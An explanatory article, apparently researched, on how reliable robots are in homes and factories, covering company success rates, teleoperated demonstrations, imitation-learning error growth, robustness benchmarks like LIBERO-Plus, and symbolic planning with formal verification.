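A family's laundry includes a variety of garments, some of which are harder for a robot to fold. Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. At those rates, about one in 20 T-shirts and five in 20 pairs of jeans would need refolding. These failures are minor because the owner can fold the garment again.

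Physical Intelligence's average success rate was lower still, at about 52%, on tasks from the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of increasingly difficult challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson that range from opening doors to frying an egg. Holson believed home robots were 15 years away when he devised the tasks, but robots began completing them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A video can show that a robot is able to unlock a door, but at a 52% success rate the robot would fail about half the time.

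A robot's skill at unlocking can also be narrow. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lockbox and in a door, taking about five times as long as a person. It oriented the key without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspected that its developers trained it on those particular locks. Neither demonstration tested the robot on an unfamiliar lock.

The strongest evidence that robots can work in homes they weren't trained in comes from laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from around 104 homes, and in new homes it performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. However, π0.5 often failed on its first try. Its successor, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

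Kitchen work is harder for robots than folding laundry. Figure's robot can load larger items such as plates and glasses into a dishwasher, but not forks. Developers have barely tested ordinary variations such as dried food or a nearly full dishwasher, and no robot has cleaned a kitchen from start to finish. Cooking also involves mistakes that can't be undone, such as burning an onion, whereas a robot that drops a towel while folding can pick it up and start again.

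### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure published the results of a more demanding test of transfer on 17 September 2026. It took a humanoid running a new model, Helix 2.5, to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning that the homes and objects were new, but it had trained the robot on all three tasks elsewhere.

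Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding for its experiments before they began. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these items appeared in the training data for the three jobs. The robot used the sofas and beds already in each home, and the engineers kept the software for each job fixed. Evaluators scored the runs without knowing which model was in control.

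The scoring rules were strict:

- In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- It had to fold each towel so that the four corners met within about an inch, in no more than three minutes.
- On the bed, the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress, with the cover smooth. The robot had one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

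A robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Partly finished jobs received no credit, and a run counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

Figure attributes most of this success to Index, its large collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. To test this, the company trained a second model with the same architecture and task-specific data but without Index, and that model succeeded in 9% of trials. Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives 8.3%. With either number, the improvement is more than sixfold, and the comparison is a good one because the models differed only in the use of Index.

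A robot that completes a whole job 56% of the time can still be quite competent at the individual steps. If the rate for tidying alone were 56%, and the robot handled each of 14 toys independently, it would have placed each toy correctly about 96% of the time. The robot could also correct itself by stepping back, shifting its stance or walking round the bed to fix a fold. The final score already includes any such recovery made within the time limits, so an owner shouldn't expect further retries to eliminate the remaining failures.

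Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a policy for its previous model, Helix 02, which it had trained on one of the same jobs using data from the place where it tested the robot. Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate in an unfamiliar house, with half as much task-specific data, which is good evidence of transfer.

The company expects more data to help. In a separate experiment, it trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting the robot's next movements fell smoothly. The errors from the smaller runs very closely predicted the error of the largest. But nobody has yet shown how much a given reduction in this error would raise the 56%.

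These are company figures without independent peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out. 爱范儿 adds that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable between the sofa cushions. The three jobs were also fairly safe, with no hot pans, full cups or glassware. Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

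### Ten months in a car plant

Figure 02, an earlier robot from Figure, worked in much easier conditions at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group reports that it supported the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars there over ten months in 2025. It picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding, moving more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Two robots took part, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

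The number of cars measures how long the line ran, not how well the robots worked. The company's claim of more than 99% placement accuracy, within a tolerance of five millimetres, is more useful, but the source is weak for such an important number because it is a newsletter repeating the claim (AI Brief, 2026). If the true rate were exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts, or roughly one every 80 minutes of operation.

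BMW also describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Ten months of such shifts would total more than 2,000 hours, so the robots cannot have kept that schedule throughout. The shortfall may reflect a gradual start rather than breakdowns, but anyone calculating availability from the pilot would first need to know the reason.

BMW had to adapt its plant to the robots. It added safety barriers and partitions and improved its 5G coverage, Market Business News reports. It also involved its production IT, occupational safety and shop-floor logistics specialists early, and connected the robots to its existing systems through standard interfaces, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*. A household would not have the staff or space for most of these measures.

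BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and later announced that it would use the newer Figure 03 at Spartanburg to put parts in sequence for the assembly line. This task is more varied than loading a welding fixture, so its results should be more informative about unstructured environments.

### Batteries, wear, hands and falls

A robot with a perfect policy still fails if a cable breaks. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies to examine physical failures in 15 models of an earlier generation of unmanned ground vehicles, used in search and rescue or by the military. One study covered the World Trade Center rescue effort, and another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years.

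*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) cited a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours in the field. With a mean of 6 hours, a robot with a constant failure rate would have completed about 26% of eight-hour shifts without a failure. Those robots are two decades old, so the figures cannot be applied to current humanoids. Evidence on today's hardware is more scattered and comes mainly from manufacturers.

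Batteries limit how long a robot can work. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough or sloping ground. 1X's home humanoid, NEO, runs for about four hours on its 842-watt-hour battery, according to manufacturer's figures in Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*. That is long enough to clear a table several times, but the robot has to plan its charging around longer jobs.

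Joints, cables and electronics can also fail, either early in a robot's life or after long use. Figure now puts each new Figure 03 through more than 80 functional tests, including thousands of squats and shoulder presses, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. Such tests catch parts that are faulty from the start, but they are less informative about wear from long use, such as in a wrist that has loaded dishwashers for two years.

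SkildAI, a robotics company, has demonstrated a learned controller that adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs. Such a controller could keep a damaged robot upright long enough to put down what it is carrying, but a demonstration doesn't show how often this would work.

Robot hands have improved quickly. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands for NEO that sense touch, control their force and resist water, which should help with wet or fragile dishes. He adds that good hardware still needs reliable autonomy. Force control lets a robot hold a wine glass gently, but its software must first recognise the glass.

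Humanoid robots walk less reliably than videos suggest. Independent demonstrations of NEO found balance problems as well as slow movement and limited autonomy, according to *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot* on the news aggregator Particle.news. When a 30-kilogram robot loses its balance in a home, it endangers people nearby as well as interrupting its task. Published data on how often current humanoids fall would be more useful than further footage of them running.

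### The people behind NEO

A robot may also appear more reliable than its software is because a person is operating it remotely. When 1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, for example, the company's website stated that NEO "works autonomously by default". Customers could schedule a session with a "1X expert" for unfamiliar tasks. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal confirmed that people had remotely controlled all of NEO's actions in her demonstration, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

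Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that NEO's remote operators wear virtual-reality headsets and do a list of chores at times the owner has chosen. They see through the robot's cameras and hear through its microphones. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO could open a door by itself but probably couldn't manage tasks longer than about 30 seconds. 爱范儿 lists fetching water from the fridge, loading a dishwasher and folding a sweater among the jobs that needed an operator.

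1X presents this as a temporary stage. The sessions produce training data, and the company is developing a model that predicts how scenes will change, which it hopes will let NEO learn more from its own experience. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in April 2026, with the first robots going to its own laboratory and internal home tests. In early October NEO was still on pre-order, with American deliveries due to start before the end of the year. 1X had not specified which functions would be autonomous at launch, according to OODA Loop.

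Remote help can make a service useful before the robot can provide it alone, so the reliability of the service and the reliability of the robot should be reported separately. Suppose NEO finishes 95 of 100 chores, and an operator performs 40 of those. The service works 95% of the time, but the robot has shown it can do only 55 of the chores by itself. The service also depends on an internet connection, an available operator and the family's willingness to let a stranger look around the house.

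Remote operation is also expensive to expand. 1X reports orders for more than 10,000 robots in the first five days. If each robot needed one hour of remote operation a day, 1X would need about 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts.

Other companies also rely on remote operators. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has told customers that most tasks will require them at first, according to BGR. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, acknowledged that many unusual situations needed remote control. Figure said its robots received no remote help during a 24-hour package-sorting run in May 2026, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*. Without such a statement, viewers cannot tell from a video whether a robot is acting on its own or being controlled remotely.

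### Impressive tasks and dependable ones

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars, where no one could repair it and radio signals took too long for anyone to steer it. Physical Intelligence's robot, by contrast, failed to fold jeans a quarter of the time. Ingenuity could drift slightly over open ground and still complete its flight, but a robot hand that misses the edge of a trouser leg has to start again. Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving.

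Good control can make up for a task's lack of tolerance for error. The battery manufacturer CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed, although such cables twist and sag. But the robots handle the same connectors and sockets all day. No robot has attempted the full job of wiring the inside of a PC, where the ports are hard to see and reach.

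In Google DeepMind's shoelace experiments, the robot succeeded less often when the starting position was less orderly. It succeeded 70% of the time on an "easy" version of the task with 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a "messy" version, even with 3,000.

This pattern rests on a modest number of cases, many reported by companies. It is also not a fixed limit, since Index raised Figure's success rate from 9% to 56% in homes that were no tidier. But tolerance for error and control over the environment still predict reliability better than how impressive a task looks. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) notes that Figure released a video of the climb in August 2026 without publishing a success rate. Climbing a ladder looks much harder than folding a towel, but the more relevant difference is that a misplaced foot can cause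 a fall, whereas a badly folded towel can be refolded.

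## Why learned control policies fail when conditions change

Vision-language-action models get most of their skill from *imitation learning*. A person steers a robot through a task, usually by remote control, while software records the camera images, the arm's posture and the operator's commands. Each recording is called a *demonstration*. Developers typically train a network on a large collection of demonstrations from many robots, then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set for one robot and its tasks. Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering 68 tasks and seven types of robot, before any fine-tuning, according to *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025).

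Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the policy's actions are from the operator's. In its simplest form the loss is an average squared difference:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i, \ell_i) - a_i \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments, $o_i$ is what the sensors registered at moment $i$, $\ell_i$ is the instruction, $a_i$ is the operator's action and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. Actual models vary the formula. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, uses the absolute difference instead of the square. π0 and π0.5 use *flow matching*, in which the network learns to turn random numbers into an action through a series of small adjustments. In every version, the loss compares the policy with the operator only at recorded moments. It contains no term for whether the mug reached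 the sink or for what the robot does in situations the operator never encountered.

Many recent policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before it uses a new camera image. At 25 commands per second, a chunk of eight actions lasts about a third of a second. Chunks give a large network time to compute, but the robot can't react to new events until the current chunk ends.

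### How small errors grow

If the kitchen robot pushes the mug against the sugar bowl, which the operator never did, its next action is likelier to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Let the task have $T$ steps, each of which can cost at most 1 if it goes wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's in situations the expert meets. Until its first slip, the policy is in exactly those situations, so the probability that it slips at some point in the task is at most $T\varepsilon$. After the slip, nothing in its training constrains it, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives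 the bound:

$$\text{extra cost} \le T\varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

A policy that makes one error per 1,000 steps could have up to 10 extra failed steps on average in a 100-step task and up to 40 in a 200-step task, so doubling a task's length can quadruple the number of failed steps. A policy that made errors equally often but recovered by the next step would average only 0.1 and 0.2 failed steps. The figures of 10 and 40 are for the worst case, which some tasks reach, but many tasks would have fewer failed steps.

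The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger, changes where the training examples come from. The robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the robot gets into, and the developers add these examples to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include the mug against the sugar bowl. The bound becomes

$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,T\varepsilon$$

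where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the robot's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always put things right within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and the 100-step task loses at most half a step.

If the wrong action shatters a wine glass, no expert can recover the task, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can do better than quadratic growth in the task's length, even if it can consult the expert during training. Corrections therefore help most with mistakes that can still be undone.

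### Why continuous movements are harder to imitate

Ross and Bagnell's argument counts each action as right or wrong, which works for a move in a board game. But a robot command such as "11.3 millimetres to the left" almost never exactly matches what the operator would have done, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. For such commands, theorists need to measure how large the errors are and how quickly they grow.

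*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of a policy trained to imitate an expert can grow exponentially even in a *stable* system, one in which the effect of a disturbance fades by itself. For example, an error that grew by 5% per step would go from one millimetre to 13 centimetres after 100 steps. The proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the demonstrations alone. A correction that steadies one unsettles the other, so a policy that tries to copy the expert will amplify its own errors in at least one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

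The theorem applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. It doesn't cover policies that output actions in chunks of several at a time, which performed better in the simulation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking helps because the policy doesn't react to its own earlier errors while the robot executes a chunk, so it can't amplify them. In a stable system, those errors shrink in the meantime.

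This explanation depends on the system being stable without the policy's help. A robot arm is often stable because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling it towards the commanded position, but a mug that has started to tip is unstable. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method can avoid exponential growth in error on every problem by learning from ordinary expert demonstrations alone. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that slightly disturbing the expert's commands at random during some recordings is enough to avoid this growth, because the demonstrations then show how to recover. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert for corrections.

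These theorems establish that hard cases exist but don't measure how often a kitchen robot will encounter one. Experiments that change one condition at a time come closer to measuring that frequency.

### What happened when researchers changed LIBERO

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for weaknesses that near-perfect scores on the LIBERO benchmark can miss. It altered the benchmark's simulated tasks in seven ways and tested ten openly available models without retraining. The table gives the average drop in success rate for all ten, calculated from the published results, and the success rates of two well-known models.

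| Change | What varied | Average drop (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera | Distance up to doubled; position within cones of 15° to 75°; direction by 2° to 10° | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose | Joint angles shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 (about 6° to 29° if these are radians) | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image quality | Blur, jitter and similar noise | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
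| Object layout | Extra objects; target moved or turned | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording | Chattier instructions; indirect descriptions of objects | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | Textures of walls, tables and floors | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Changing the wall colour reduced success much less than moving the camera. Wall colour does not affect where the hand should go, but moving the camera changes how every point in the image relates to the arm's movements. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time when the main camera was in a new position, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

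The layout tests suggest that some models had learned the target's position more than how to recognize the target. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on five of the ten models, but their success rates fell sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target.

When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under two changes at once, it succeeded less often than its results for each change alone would predict. Moving a robot to a new kitchen changes the camera height, lighting and table all at once, so tests of single changes probably understate the difficulty.

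Newer models do considerably better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training. The best model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, about two points above π0.5, and succeeds 96.2% of the time from altered starting poses. The collapse that Fei and colleagues found when starting poses changed was therefore a weakness of the 2025 models, not a permanent limit. But the *ΔWAM* model still fails about seven times as often on LIBERO-Plus as under the original conditions, where it succeeds 98.2% of the time. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult for it.

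### Instructions that don't matter and words that do

Rewording the instructions reduced success less than most other changes did, largely because the models made little use of the words. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks, picking up various objects, hardly changed. They then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, and made similar changes to other tasks. Success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task.

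In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 51.7% and π0 completed 18.5%. In most of LIBERO, the arrangement of objects is enough to identify the task. But one group of ten tasks shares a single scene, and there OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 10%, the rate expected from picking one of the ten at random. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, it completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the task it had trained on in that scene 60.9% of the time.

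Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 always turned on a simulated stove when told to "switch on the stove", but succeeded only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate on another task by 56 percentage points. Writing "pepsi" without a capital letter raised π0's success rate by 44 points. Watts and Cui tested hundreds of pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences they report are probably due to chance, but the 98-point difference on the stove task, with 50 trials per phrase, is too large for that.

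Both sets of findings make sense if a policy uses the instruction as a label for a familiar routine. The policy doesn't need the label when a scene goes with only one routine, so the developers could leave the instruction blank. When several routines are possible, the policy uses the label to choose between them, and an unfamiliar label may lead it to choose the wrong one or none. The results for π0.5 fit this account. Convoluted rewording reduced its success from 97% to 47% on tasks it had been fine-tuned on, but made no measurable difference on other tasks, where it succeeded about half the time however Watts and Cui phrased the request.

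Models also differ in which cue they rely on. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene. Three, including OpenVLA-OFT, reached for the location associated with the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, reached for where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now elsewhere. The first group would appear indifferent to wording and the second sensitive to it, but neither reliably looked for the named object.

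The same study traced the problem inside π0.5. Its internal attention to the object's name did follow the object to its new position, but the arm mostly went to the old one. The instruction can influence π0.5's actions through the image, by marking where the named object is, or directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked one route at a time in 200 trials with moved objects:

| Route from instruction to action | Reaches to the moved object |
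|---|---|
| Both open | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

So the model had located the object and was using its location, but the direct route often overrode this with a remembered location. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. An ordinary benchmark would never reveal the conflict because the object's remembered and real locations are the same. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar problem with paraphrased instructions, where the language part of the network preserved the information about the correct task but the part that produces actions mishandled it.

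Developers can reduce these errors without retraining the policy. Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. Watts and Cui had a language model rewrite each request into wording that the policy handled well, for example by changing "hot plate" to "stove". This raised π0.5's success on fine-tuned tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% but did not improve its success on other tasks. Rewriting takes little effort, but it adapts the request to the policy's vocabulary without broadening what the policy can do.

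### Why contact is harder than navigation

Contact leaves less room for error than navigation, and it also changes the physics abruptly. For example, an arm wiping a plate might use a controller that pushes back with 2,000 newtons for every metre it is out of position. The sponge would press with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, on a plate five millimetres higher than the robot estimates, but would not touch one five millimetres lower. An error this small would make no difference to a robot driving past the table.

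Friction adds a quantity that cameras can't measure directly. Two fingers that each squeeze a mug with force $F$ can hold it only if

$$2\mu F \ge mg$$

where $m$ is the mug's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between fingers and mug. For a 300-gram mug, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.5, and with more than 7 if water reduces it to 0.2. The wet mug and the dry one may look identical. A paper cup also sets an upper limit on the force, so the robot has to find a range that it can't see.

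People solve this problem largely by feel, but many learned policies have no sense of touch. The policies compared by Zhang, Qi and Zheng, for example, received images from three cameras and the posture of the arms. Cameras are also least informative at the moment of contact, when the gripper tends to block the view.

Cloth is even harder for learned policies to handle than rigid objects. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid mug, but a pair of shorts can crumple in countless ways, and any set of demonstrations covers only a tiny share of them.

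### How policies fail on real robots

Zhang, Qi and Zheng compared three vision-language-action models (π0, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B) with ACT, a smaller policy that takes no instructions and learns each task from scratch. A two-armed robot used each policy to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a laptop bag and fold shorts. They ran 50 trials per task and condition, but some of their percentages, such as 87%, are impossible with exactly 50 trials, so the figures are approximate.

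With familiar objects in familiar positions, π0 succeeded in about 72% of trials and ACT in 48%. When the objects were new and in random positions, π0 fell to 59% and ACT to 6%. The other two VLAs' average success rate never exceeded 14%. π0 and ACT trained on each task separately while the others learned all the tasks together, so the comparison is not entirely even.

The size of the drop depended on the job. With new objects, π0's success at wiping a dish fell only from 87% to 81%, but its success at unzipping a bag, which requires gripping a tiny tab, fell from 67% to 37%. Four kinds of failure kept recurring:

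- The gripper arrived beside the object but missed it or held it at the wrong angle, especially if the target was small or thin. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B got the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, then often failed to pick up the sponge because they were less than a centimetre off.
- The gripper opened too early or too late when placing an object.
- On longer jobs, small deviations accumulated until the arm was off course, often while something blocked the cameras' view.
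- The robot carried out the wrong job. In one case, the instruction to put the sponge in the pot set off the dish-wiping routine.

The third failure is an example of the compounding that the theory describes, and the fourth is a real-world counterpart of the LIBERO results on instructions. Zhang, Qi and Zheng attribute many of the others to noisy depth measurements and delays between sensing and movement. They add that problems often occurred together, which makes it hard to identify the cause of any one failure.

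### What better training has achieved

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied data. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs under varied conditions. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from altered starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training and test variations came from the same automated process, so the result shows robustness only to kinds of change that the developers had thought of. A robot facing a kind they had left out would need to notice during the task that something was wrong.

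More demonstrations of the same task can help some policies too. With 100 demonstrations of folding shorts, none of the four policies in Zhang, Qi and Zheng's comparison succeeded. With 200, π0 succeeded about half the time, while the other three still failed every trial.

Training in a variety of real homes has also helped only partly. After training in about 104 homes, the π0.5 model performed almost as well in unfamiliar homes as in familiar ones, but the robot wasn't dependable in either.

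*Reinforcement learning* lets a policy improve from its own attempts by making actions that led to success more likely. Like DAgger, it trains the policy on situations the robot gets into, including those that follow a mistake. Physical Intelligence applied it to real robots in 2025 with a method called Recap. People mark the robot's attempts as successes or failures and sometimes step in to correct it. A second network learns to estimate how promising each situation is, and the policy learns to favour actions that improved the robot's prospects. The company reported that Recap roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks and more than doubled tasks completed per hour.

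A robot trained with reinforcement learning still needs to practise each task, and people must judge its attempts and tidy up after them. If the reward depends only on the final result, the policy has no reason to avoid dropping a mixer on the way to a cabinet. Practice in one setting may also not carry over to another. In tests by Fei and colleagues, RIPT-VLA, a model refined with reinforcement learning, scored 97.5% on the LIBERO benchmark. It scored 58.3% when the camera was moved and 36.7% when the starting poses were altered, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT in both cases.

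Videos of people doing everyday tasks offer far more variety than robot demonstrations, because recording them doesn't require a robot. They account for most of Figure's success in 30 unfamiliar homes. A video shows where a hand went, but not how hard the fingers pressed or what they felt. The three jobs in Figure's test seldom require precise force, so the result doesn't show how much such videos would help with a task that does, such as picking up a wet wine glass.

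## Planning with an explicit model of the task and the world

Nobody can confirm that a robot will follow an instruction by inspecting its learned policy before it moves. A *symbolic planner* allows part of this check because it works from a written description of the world, the goal and the available actions. For example, the instruction to a household robot might be "bring the red book to the sofa without crossing the wet floor", which extends an example in Quartey's thesis.

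### Writing the request as symbols

The description consists of *predicates*, statements about particular objects that are either true or false. At the start, the true ones are on(book, table), at(robot, door) and handempty. The planner treats any statement not on this list, such as on(book, sofa), as false.

An *action model* lists what an action requires and what it changes:

| pick(book, table) | |
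|---|---|
| Preconditions | on(book, table), at(robot, table), handempty |
| Facts it adds | holding(book) |
| Facts it removes | on(book, table), handempty |

If $s$ is the set of true facts, the robot may use the action only when $s$ contains all the preconditions. The new set of facts is then

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{removed facts}) \cup \text{added facts}$$

and everything else stays as it was. The robot can't begin by picking up the book, because it is at the door. The planner therefore searches for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes: go to the table, pick up the book, go to the sofa, put the book down. If the owner also wants a vase brought over, the planner can apply the same action models to the vase.

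A goal such as on(book, sofa) says nothing about the route. *Linear temporal logic* adds operators for requirements over time, including $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathbf{G}$ for "always". If "wet" means that the robot is on the wet floor, the request becomes

$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{on}(\text{book}, \text{sofa}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{wet}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The second half has a practical drawback. No finite run can establish "always", since the robot might cross the wet floor an hour after delivering the book. The operator $\mathbf{U}$, for "until", limits the ban to the delivery:

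$$\neg\text{wet} \;\,\mathbf{U}\;\, \bigl(\text{on}(\text{book}, \text{sofa}) \wedge \neg\text{wet}\bigr)$$

Software can convert this formula into an *automaton*, a small diagram of the task's progress. Here it has three states: the robot has not yet delivered the book, has delivered it, or has broken the rule. The planner looks for steps that lead from the first state to the second.

Whoever writes the formula must also decide what "crossing" means. If "wet" is true only when a wheel touches the patch, the robot may hold the book over the water.

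### Finding steps and movements together

The four steps are useless if the robot can't physically carry them out, so task and motion planning chooses grasps, standing positions and paths along with the steps. It treats the wet patch as an obstacle, like a wall, and searches for a path around it.

Suppose the only dry route passes through a 70-centimetre gap between a bookcase and a wall. A robot 60 centimetres wide fits through, but if it holds the book by one edge so that the book sticks out 15 centimetres to the side, the two together are too wide. A planner that had already fixed the grasp would find no path. A task and motion planner can go back and try a grasp that keeps the book in front of the robot. If no grasp works, it can look for different steps, such as moving a chair to open another route. PDDLStream, one such method, connects the search over steps to procedures that generate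 and test grasps, positions and paths.

### What a check of the plan proves

A successful check proves a conditional statement: if the description is right and every action has its modelled effects, the robot will deliver the book without crossing the wet floor. The check can cover a combination of steps that nobody has ever tried, and it can run before anything moves. But it leaves several assumptions untested:

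- The formula expresses what the person meant, and "book" refers to the right book.
- Perception has found the book and the whole wet patch. Failing to detect a puddle is not evidence that the floor is dry, but a planner that treats missing facts as false will plan as if it were.
- Each skill does what its model specifies, so that picking up the book really leaves it in the hand.
- The map is current. If someone has mopped another strip since the robot last looked, the "dry" route may be wet.

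Suppose the interpretation is right 95% of the time, the map is right 95% of the time, and each of the four skills works 98% of the time. If these are independent, a robot with a flawless planner would succeed in about $0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.98^4 \approx 83\%$ of its attempts. The planner removes only errors in combining the steps. A separate safety filter has to keep the robot within safe limits when someone walks into its path.

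### Proving what an agent will choose

Some robots run a program that keeps choosing goals and plans as new information arrives, so checking one plan isn't enough. A common design is the *belief-desire-intention* agent. Its beliefs are the information it stores about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. For example, the agent might have a rule to take the other route if it believes the direct one is wet.

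Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify such programs with *model checking*, in which software searches every possible execution for one that violates a stated property. They first work out which kinds of information can reach the agent, then explore all combinations of them, so the result holds for any sensor input.

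What they prove is deliberately narrower than safety in the world. Instead of showing that nothing bad ever happens, they show that the agent never believes that something bad is happening:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{bad} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". Applied to the book, the proof could show that the robot never chooses a route it believes to be wet. If the floor sensor reports a puddle as dry, the robot may drive straight through it without violating the property.

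Dennis and colleagues prefer to verify an agent's decisions separately, because a proof about the real world needs a model of that world, and the model's assumptions can end up hidden from users. They state any assumptions about the surroundings openly. This narrower approach suits cases where the agent replaces a human operator and the question is whether it would make the same decision from the same information. They applied the method to search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control.

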